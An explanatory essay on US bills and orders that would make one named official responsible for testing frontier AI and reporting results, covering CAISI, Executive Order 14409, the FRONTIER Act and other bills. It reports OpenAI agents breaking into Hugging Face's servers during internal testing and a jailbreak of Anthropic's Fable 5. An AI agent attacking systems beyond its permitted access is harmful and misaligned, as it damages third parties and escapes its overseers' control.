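# Laws that make one official responsible for testing frontier AI and reporting the results

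## What the mandate is, and how frontier AI is tested in the United States now

A single-official mandate is a law that gives one named office-holder a duty, a deadline and a fixed report to make. Legislators have used roughly similar laws for drug review and weapons testing, and bills now before Congress would do something similar for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Drafters often define these models by the amount of computation used to train them, with 10^26 operations as a common threshold. The official's duty would be safety evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous capabilities and harmful behavior, and testing the strength of its safeguards.

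### The five parts

A bare mandate fits into five sentences. These are invented:

> (1) The Director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is personally responsible for carrying out this Act.
>
> (2) The Director shall evaluate the safety of every frontier model that a developer plans to release for the first time or after a major modification.
>
> (3) The Director shall finish each evaluation and give the developer the findings within 45 days of receiving access to the model.
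>
> (4) By March 1 of each year, the Director shall publish the date of access, date of completion, tests and results for every evaluation, and the number of late evaluations.
>
> (5) If the Director misses a deadline, the developer may release the model, and the Director shall explain the delay to Congress in writing within 10 days.

The mandate has a named official, a duty triggered by a "covered release", a deadline, a recurring performance report, and a consequence for failure. The consequence includes a default rule for what happens to the model when the official is late.

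If (1) assigned the duty to "the Secretary, in consultation with the heads of other appropriate agencies" instead of the Director, the duty would still exist on paper. But when an evaluation ran late, staff at each agency could truthfully say they were waiting for another agency, and a congressional committee that wanted an answer would have to guess whom to summon.

Without (2), the Director must report annually but can choose what to examine. A drafter is more likely to keep the duty and leave out the trigger ("shall evaluate frontier models, as appropriate") than to omit (2) entirely. The effect is nearly the same, because nobody can then show that a particular model should have been evaluated and wasn't.

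Without (3), the Director has no deadline. If the law includes (3) but not (5), the Director faces no consequences for missing the deadline, and the developer doesn't know on day 46 whether it may release its model, though its lawyers will presumably conclude that it may.

Without (4), outsiders could not tell whether the Director had tested every model thoroughly and on time or had done nothing for a year. American testing has been close to that condition since June 2026.

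Even the complete version includes no power to make a developer hand over access. The 45 days begin only when the developer does so, which means a developer can keep them from starting by withholding access.

### What a safety evaluation consists of

One small example of this testing is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that someone might ask for either useful or harmful purposes, such as how to synthesize a compound. Scale AI, a data company, built it with the Commerce Department's AI testing office and released it in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It is meant to measure "uplift", the help a model gives a user beyond what that person already knows. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically got about half the questions right. The best got roughly 67% right.

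The safeguard results were worse. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse questions that carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dual-use, it usually answered. Scale also kept the questions private, because developers' models learn the answers to widely shared tests, which inflates their scores. That is a good reason to keep test questions secret, but keeping results secret is a separate matter. A score on written questions also does not establish whether a novice using the model could make something dangerous, which is what an official wants to know.

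Harmful behavior is harder to test than chemistry knowledge, especially in agents, which are models that take many steps on their own. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluation, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check whether the final booking is correct. An agent can pass that check and still have made a serious mistake along the way, so an evaluator has to read the whole sequence of steps. There is no standard process for doing this yet.

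Three kinds of organization run these tests. Developers test their own models first and have the fullest access, but they have an obvious interest in the results. Government testers can bring classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, but in the United States they see a model before release only if the developer agrees. The third kind is independent evaluation groups, such as METR and Redwood Research. *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by the nonprofit Protect Democracy, recounts how OpenAI invited both groups in after its agents broke into the servers of the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. Using some 1,300 agent transcripts, the groups established that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They needed the invitation because AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or do without them, as the Associated Press notes. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who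 has a bill to make government review mandatory, told an audience in November that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk.

A test result that arrives after a model's release cannot inform the decision to release it, and how useful the result still is depends on how the model was released. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can add safeguards later or withdraw it, but a developer that has published the weights (the trained parameters, which anyone can then download and run) cannot withdraw the model. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. The US government's assessment of that model, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists, can do little more than warn buyers and inform policy.

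But even a test before release can come too late. The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was testing models internally, so a duty that starts at release, like the one in sentence (2), would not have covered it.

### CAISI

The Commerce Department office that runs these tests is the closest thing the United States has to an office where a named official could sit. According to MeriTalk, the Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. The White House's executive order on AI that year had called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". The institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and it carried out a first joint evaluation with its British counterpart, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according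 to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), a wiki-style page.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within NIST, which described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing (NIST, 2025). On May 5, 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release (AI Law Wiki, 2026). On September 29 President Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and by October 2026 the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most bills and commentary still use CAISI.

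Congress has passed no statute creating the center under any of its three names, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* pointed out in June 2026. CAISI therefore works by agreement. Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to its staff, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put it in July.

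It also means an administration can change what the center does by telling it to. In June 2026 officials instructed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. CAISI still published at least one assessment after that, of GLM-5.2. But in November the Associated Press found that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

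Members of both parties support putting the center into law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who has led that effort, argues that it is unhealthy for each administration to start a new agency. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, agreed at a House hearing covered by MeriTalk, and added that the center should concentrate on standards. A law could therefore make CAISI permanent without requiring it to evaluate any particular model, meet a deadline for doing so, or publish anything.

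### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is the current federal policy on testing before release. Section 3 gave a 60-day task to three departments: Treasury; War (the renamed Defense Department), acting through the National Security Agency (NSA); and Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency. They had to consult the White House chief of staff, the President's science adviser and the Commerce Department, among others. The order does not mention CAISI.

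The departments had to produce a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which the Director of the NSA designates a model a "covered frontier model". They also had to produce a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, which are organizations that get the model early. Earlier drafts had set 90 days for government access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

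The order contains some elements of the mandate in the five invented sentences, but applies them to different tasks. It names an official, the NSA Director, to decide which models count, but no one has to determine whether a model is safe to release. It sets a deadline for building the framework, but not for evaluating a model. The government gets access to any given model for at most 30 days and does not have to finish an evaluation in that time. The order requires no public report and attaches no consequence to a missed date. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA Director both sets the threshold and applies it, which leaves no qualified outsider in a position to catch an error. It proposes using federally funded research centers, which take no money from developers, as assessors.

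Very little is publicly known about how the framework works in practice. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that on August 3 a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline, but would not describe its contents or say when companies would start using it. "Just because things are unclassified", the official said, did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone". A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way.

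Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The first release of records ran to 132 pages, nearly all blacked out or greyed over, as screenshots in Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) show. On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found in a further search. Bot Mutiny, a small outlet, went through the index, and its *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists among them a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31. The government invoked three exemptions for that document, including Exemption 1, which covers classified national security information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless someone classified the document later or only parts of it are classified.

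The framework is voluntary, but the government also has stronger powers over the developers who use it. Ten days after the order, an export-control directive from the Commerce Department led to the worldwide suspension of two Anthropic models, by Protect Democracy's account. The White House has also added more voluntary commitments. On September 29 six technology companies signed a one-page accord promising internal controls and outside audits, and on October 4 the President announced a "Super Intelligence Force" that is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That report has a deadline, but it is a single report on AI in general and would not show which models the government tested or what it found.

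### Would a name and a fixed report help?

Anyone drafting a mandate has to consider whether naming one person and setting requirements for the report can make evaluation both timely and credible. The findings would need to arrive while they can still change a release, and give people who distrust the developer or the administration grounds to believe them.

The best argument for yes is that duties spread over several offices tend to go undone, or get done where nobody can see. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that maneuvering over which agencies would lead threatened to undermine the June order. The order's history counts against the simple version of this argument, since by the White House's account three departments with a shared duty met their 60-day deadline. But they had no duty to show the result. Neither did CAISI, and officials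 could stop its reports with an instruction because no statute required them. Had sentence (4) been law, officials giving that instruction would have been asking a particular person to break it, and that person would have had a reason and a legal ground to refuse. On this view, naming an official and requiring a report are each much less effective without the other.

The argument against the mandate is that testing is short of access, staff and valid tests, and naming an official supplies none of these. Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that AI capabilities are growing fast while the capacity to check them is not. According to his biography there, he established CAISI. DualChem, a set of chemistry questions, was the first benchmark from a partnership that Scale and the government announced in February 2025, and it took about twenty months from that announcement.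 There is no standard test for agents. A Director without enough access, staff or valid tests could still meet every deadline by running whatever tests exist on whatever access the developer allows, and the annual report would look complete. That could even do harm if readers assumed that an evaluation done on time was done well. Supporters of a mandate can reply that Congress would learn about the shortage from a public list of refused access and missing tests, but this works only if the law also requires the Director to report those things.

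## Which officials current bills and laws name, and what they must do

No bill now in Congress has all five parts of a single-official mandate. The bill that creates a new named official does not require that official to test anything, and the bill with the firmest deadline for testing assigns it to an agency instead of a person.

Two House members, Representative Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have done most of the drafting. In June 2026 they released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which was nearly 270 pages long by FedScoop's count. On July 23 Obernolte introduced a 74-page successor, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). Trahan was one of its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

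Three other bills assign some or all of the work to agencies outside the Commerce Department. S. 2938, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, gives the role to the Secretary of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, relies on the NSA, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the terms of the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let Homeland Security order a shutdown.

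| Text | Who holds the duty | Does the official test models? | Deadlines for the official | What the official must produce | Sanction or default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Director of CAISI, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints | Yes, but no event triggers a test | None for tests | Annual report to two committees; annual incident report to Congress and the President | Developers pay up to $1 million per violation per day; none for the Director |
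| FRONTIER Act, most sections | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary appoints | No | Three sets of rules within 180 days | Annual incident report to Congress and the President | Same fines for developers; none for the Under Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Secretary of Commerce | Only where the Secretary has published methods | 30 days to decide a developer's challenge | Each order to four committees within 3 days; a report twice a year | Orders lapse after 45 or 90 days |
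| S. 2938 | Secretary of Energy | Yes | 360 days for a plan | Plan to Congress for permanent oversight | Release needs approval |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Yes, before release and after substantial modifications | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Recommendations to the developer | Developer may deploy if the review is late |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | No | 90 days for rules | Rules on keeping a shutdown ability | Companies pay up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |

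The June draft, S. 2938 and the American AI Security Act would require someone in government to evaluate models. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would have officials write rules and receive reports, and the FRONTIER Act would also have them license private assessors. Neither Obernolte text sets a performance target for the official, and the published accounts of the other three bills describe none.

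### From a CAISI Director to an Under Secretary

The June draft would have put CAISI into law. The Secretary of Commerce would have had 60 days to establish the center and another three months to appoint its Director. The draft gave the Director 27 duties, the second of which was to evaluate American and foreign AI systems. Others included compiling, with the Secretary of Labor, a list of occupations that should get AI training, and studying how the government could use AI against fraud.

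That duty had no trigger, so a Director who tested one American system a year could have claimed to meet it. The section on CAISI also gave the Director no right to see a model before release. Developers would have had to open their records and systems to independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to assess a developer's safety practices, but the Director's own evaluations would have depended on what developers chose to share.

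Anything a developer shared could become public only with that developer's consent. A test score is arguably the government's own information, but if the Director published one over a company's objection, the company would probably contest the Director's right to do so. The Director also had to consult the White House science office, three Cabinet departments and the intelligence agencies when developing evaluation methods, and any of them could slow the work.

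Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act dropped the Director and gave most of the powers to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. One sentence in the bill's list of definitions creates the position and specifies only that the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong forum post, points out that the bill never mentions CAISI and omits the June draft's $100 million a year and special hiring powers.

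The sponsors may not have given up on CAISI. On June 25 the House Science Committee had advanced a separate Obernolte bill to put CAISI into law and authorize money for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte may have meant the two bills as a pair, with CAISI testing models and the Under Secretary regulating companies. Committee jurisdiction may also have played a part. The June draft's Director would have sent the annual report to House Science, while the FRONTIER Act's emergency notices go to House Energy and Commerce. But nothing in the FRONTIER Act connects the Under Secretary's work to CAISI's, so the Under Secretary could license assessors and approve their methods without consulting CAISI.

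### What the Under Secretary would do

The Under Secretary would have to issue three sets of rules within 180 days of enactment. The first would set the minimum contents of a "frontier AI framework", a developer's written protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The second would govern the licensing of IVOs, and the third would define which changes to a model or a framework are large enough to count as modifications.

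After that, the Under Secretary mostly receives documents. Developers must report a critical safety incident, such as theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, within 72 hours (the June draft allowed 15 days). Large developers must send a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire an IVO, which sends the Under Secretary an assessment at least every six months.

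The Under Secretary must review every incident report that a developer submits, but has no matching duty to review the IVO assessments. This is strange, because the assessments contain the outside judgment on whether a company's safeguards are adequate. The June draft required the Director to review them and to publish periodic summaries with the center's responses. Under the July text, the Under Secretary may order an extra assessment at any time, obtain the unredacted report and revoke an IVO's license. These powers are useful only if the Under Secretary has read the reports.

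An IVO assessment reviews a company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, which is different from testing a model. IVOs would probably run tests as part of the review, and they must describe their benchmarks and methods when they apply for a license. But the bill does not require an outsider to test a particular model before release. The developer must publish its own risk assessments by the day of release, and can then release the model whatever they show, unless its own framework forbids it or the Secretary intervenes.

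One argument for this design is that the number of private assessors might grow faster than a federal office could hire staff. Assessors would also have a legal right of access to records and systems, which CAISI has never had. Their assessments would cover a developer's internal use of its models, so they could have included the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face break-in. The drawback is that the named official would be responsible for the quality of the licensing and would not examine the models directly.

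A slow official could also stop the main requirement from ever taking effect. Under the July text, very large developers must hire an IVO within one year of the date the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. If the Under Secretary licenses nobody, the year never starts. The June draft set the deadline at one year after enactment, whether or not an IVO was available, which could have unfairly left companies in breach because the government was late. Congress would at least learn of a delay under the July text, because its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, would have to report every year on how many licensed IVOs exist and whether they can meet demand.

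The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise, but not lower, the computing, revenue and spending thresholds that determine which companies and models it covers. Yet it requires the Under Secretary to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing, which is normally a reason to lower a threshold.

### The power to stop a model

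The FRONTIER Act gives its strongest power to the Secretary of Commerce, who may under section 8 suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement.

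If the Secretary has published methods that bear on the finding, the Secretary must first use them to prepare a technical assessment, which is the closest the bill comes to a government test. The Secretary does not have to prepare one if they have published no methods or if the order is provisional. A Secretary who wanted more discretion would therefore have a reason not to publish methods.

Section 8 also has the best reporting duties in the bill, all of which fall on the Secretary alone. The Secretary must send each order to Congress within three days, and must report twice a year on every order issued, renewed, rescinded or lapsed and on the outcome of every hearing and lawsuit.

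An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to respond. The Secretary's twice-yearly report to Congress must cover orders but need not cover referrals, so the Secretary could do nothing about a referral and leave it out of the report. Adding "each referral received and the action taken" to the list of things the Secretary must report would fix this.

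Section 8 would also become the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. It might have blocked the export-control directive that led to the suspension of two Anthropic models in June, depending on Commerce's grounds for issuing it.

### Reports on incidents and reports on the official

From January 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the President an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents the office had reviewed. Congress would learn how often models had gone wrong, but not whether the Under Secretary had issued the rules on time, how long IVO applications had waited, or how many assessments nobody had opened.

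The June draft came closer to requiring a performance report. It required the Director to give two committees a yearly description of "any goals, priorities, and metrics for guiding and evaluating" the center's work. The word "any" weakens this requirement, since a Director with no metrics could truthfully report none. The draft also did not require results against whatever metrics existed. It did require the same report to cover gaps in the center's staff, and a separate report to cover gaps in the Director's legal authority. The FRONTIER Act does not require the Director to report any of this information.

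The draft would also have ended the section on CAISI three years after enactment. If Congress had passed it in December 2026, the Director would have sent two annual incident reports before the section expired. A sunset forces Congress to review the record before renewing the law, but in this case Congress would have had little to review.

### Energy, the NSA and Homeland Security

S. 5616, a 2024 Senate bill, would have created a dedicated federal office called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. It also provided for oversight of frontier models, certain chips and rented cloud infrastructure. The bill expired when that Congress ended. The FRONTIER Act regulates the companies that build models, but not chips or cloud providers.

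Under S. 2938 the Secretary of Energy would run the testing program, and models would need approval before release. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would also have to give Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, based on the program's test results. According to Biometric Update, the plan would have to analyze observed capabilities such as self-replication and "scheming behaviors". This is a useful requirement because the Secretary couldn't write the plan without testing models first. But the plan is due only once, and 360 days is a short time to build tests, run them and draw conclusions. The DualChem question set alone took longer than that. Biometric Update also expects both industry and civil-liberties advocates to question why an energy agency should approve AI models.

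The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026, is the current bill closest to the five invented sentences. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans before first releasing it, and again after substantially modifying it. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk reports that the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations to deploy the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

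This bill makes access compulsory, which the five sentences do not. It is weaker on naming an official and requiring a report. It assigns the duty to the NSA, and the Commerce Department would write the underlying regulations in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. MeriTalk mentions no recurring report to Congress or the public, and much of what the NSA learned about weapons would presumably be classified anyway.

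Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on July 23 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring companies to keep the ability to stop their systems. Companies would report incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. The bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers the system to others, the operator must also have earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year.

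Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but it might not have applied to that event. Broadband Breakfast explains that the bill covers only incidents that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to third parties. An unreleased model carried out the break-in while it was being tested, so the incident seems to meet neither condition.

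### States, the European Union and Britain

California and New York have already passed laws of this kind, but they require less of their officials. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must summarize them in an anonymized annual report. The FRONTIER Act's annual incident report closely resembles this one. SB 53 makes the state attorney general responsible for fines. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, places an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services. Neither state's law requires an official to test a model.

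The FRONTIER Act would displace much of this. It bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* that Rep. Trahan's office issued with the July text names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. But the word "new" makes it less certain than the sponsors suggest that the Act would override those laws. It could mean obligations beyond the federal ones, which would include those in existing state laws, or only obligations that a state adds after the Act passes. Anyone who reuses the clause should specify which meaning they intend.

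State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports that developers and IVOs send to the Under Secretary, and could sue developers for violations. If the Under Secretary ignored an incident report, up to fifty attorneys general might have read it and could act against the company, but they could not force the Under Secretary to act.

The EU's AI Act makes an institution, the European Commission, responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission works through its AI Office. Under Article 92, the office may evaluate a model when the developer's documents do not settle whether it complies, or when the office needs to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can require access to the model to do so, which gives it more power over a developer than CAISI has. But the article does not require evaluations, and no named person has to explain why a model went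 untested.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Parliament has passed no act that establishes it or defines its duties. Ministers created it and could redirect it, so its legal position resembles CAISI's.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill not passed by then expires. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pushing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September, with added language on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face break-in. Lieu argues that his shutdown bill could pass in the remaining weeks. He will have more influence in January, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on November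 18.

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Trahan will therefore be in the majority, and Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's sponsor, will be in the minority.

Trahan is already rewriting the bill. On November 19 she released an outline of a new version, which provides for an Office of AI Security and would replace the ban on state rules with what she calls a "federal floor", overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in place. A week later, Broadband Breakfast found no bill text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.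 Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

An Office of AI Security would, at least on paper, answer the complaint that the July bill has an official but no office. When the text appears, the main question will be whether that office would test models. Lieu is also drafting a testing, auditing and disclosure bill with its own floor, so the new House could begin with two Democratic versions.

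Which official gets the job may depend partly on which committee moves first. The Science Committee advanced the CAISI bill, the Homeland Security Committee has the shutdown bill, and Energy and Commerce shares the American AI Security Act with Intelligence. A select panel on AI could avoid this problem. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become Speaker, declined in October to rule one out. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against such a panel to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

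Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models, but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Fifty-six senators are four short of the sixty needed to end a filibuster, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. His June order ruled out mandatory preclearance under its own framework. A bill would need Republican votes, so Obernolte's absence would be a real loss for Trahan.

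## Choosing the official

A drafter has to decide the official's rank and department, who appoints them, and whether the job goes to one person or a commission. The answers depend on what making one person responsible is meant to achieve.

### Why one name might matter

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". This problem arises when so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for it. Thompson wanted to hold individuals responsible for what they personally did or failed to do, and he did not accept "others contributed too" as an excuse. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that punishes people for things they could not have known about or prevented. He also rejected blaming everyone equally, because that lets each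 person off lightly.

A law that names one official is meant to make that possible by deciding in advance who is responsible for testing and reporting. But Thompson also observed that leaders who publicly take full responsibility often lose nothing by it, and that their announcement tends to end the inquiry. The same could happen if the named official doesn't control the testing.

Accountability can also improve a person's judgment, but only under certain conditions, according to *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's review of psychology experiments. People think more carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience asks how they reached the judgment, not only whether it turned out well.

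Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger (1989) ran one of the clearest of these experiments. They asked students for their views on political issues and told some of them that they would have to justify their answers to another person. Students who expected a liberal or conservative listener gave answers closer to that listener's politics. Those who didn't know the listener's politics thought in a more complex way if they had not yet stated a position. Students who learned of the listener only after stating a position mostly defended it.

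The students in these experiments had far less at stake than a federal official, so the effects may be larger or smaller in government. The conditions are still useful to someone drafting a law. The official should know from the start what she will have to explain, and should have to explain her methods as well as her conclusions. She also needs readers other than her superiors. People in the experiments drifted toward the listener's view when they knew it, and an official may do the same if she knows what her boss thinks and her boss can fire her.

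### Who decided on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In the summer of 2026 the government restricted two Anthropic models and held back one from OpenAI. It is still hard to say who made those decisions.

Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with extra cybersecurity safeguards, on June 9. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a person close to the company who told Reuters that the government had worked with Anthropic to test the model and had approved its release. The article doesn't name anyone who gave that approval. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the events that followed to a researcher at Amazon, who reported a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive then told the government about it.

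On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employs. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

At least three explanations for the order then appeared. Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw, cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. Anthropic understood the problem to be the jailbreak, which it said had turned up only minor flaws that other public models could also find. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a senior official had complained about how the company responded to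 the concerns. All three explanations could be true, but the government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) examined it, so outsiders could not check which had mattered.

Lutnick formally made the decisions. He wrote the June 12 order and, two weeks later, a letter that let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. His department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review described in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks and to work with the government on standards for future releases, according to *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (Outlook Business, 2026).

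The rest comes from reporters' reconstructions. Transformer describes a contest for influence among former AI czar David Sacks, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders and, apparently to a lesser extent, Lutnick. It also cites a Politico list of seven officials who weighed in on the first response to Mythos, none of them from CAISI. Chris Fall, who led CAISI then, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline, apparently with little effect.

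Even less is public about GPT-5.6. OpenAI delayed the full launch at the government's request and gave access only to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". The government later approved the launch, and Transformer reports that CAISI again had only a marginal role. Neither Transformer nor Outlook Business identifies who made the request or gave the approval.

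Lutnick signed the Anthropic letters, but if Transformer is right, he had less say than several people who signed nothing. A single signature therefore does not prove that one person made the decision. Although responsibility was divided, the government acted within three days of Fable's release. It used a power over emerging technologies that Commerce had never used before, according to an export-control expert cited by Reuters. But the government gave the public no clear reason, and no sign that the test results had affected the decision.

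A mandate would have required one official to sign and date a finding on Fable 5. The President's advisers could still have overruled it on June 12, but Congress would have known what they had overruled and which official to ask about it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October the President created another group, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the director of the Office of Personnel Management, Scott Kupor. The group reports to the President and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). None of these four officials comes from the Commerce Department, where the government's main AI testers work.

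The group has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its only firm duty is the 120-day report, due about February 1, 2027, which must also cover the government's role. Kupor has said the group is considering how the government could verify companies' safety claims, perhaps through outside auditors who report to company boards (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*).

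Clayton chairs a discussion about policy and has no duty to test a model, so he is not the single official that a mandate needs. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to him and the President's science adviser on October 13 to ask for more testing capacity at CAISI and the Energy Department's laboratories, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Neither man runs CAISI or the laboratories.

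### A department head or a specialist

A cabinet secretary can move staff and money, sign binding orders and get a meeting with the President. The best argument for giving the duty to the Secretary of Commerce is that Fall apparently could do none of this in June. But a secretary has hundreds of other duties and will delegate this one. If an evaluation runs late, the secretary will truthfully say that the specialists were handling it.

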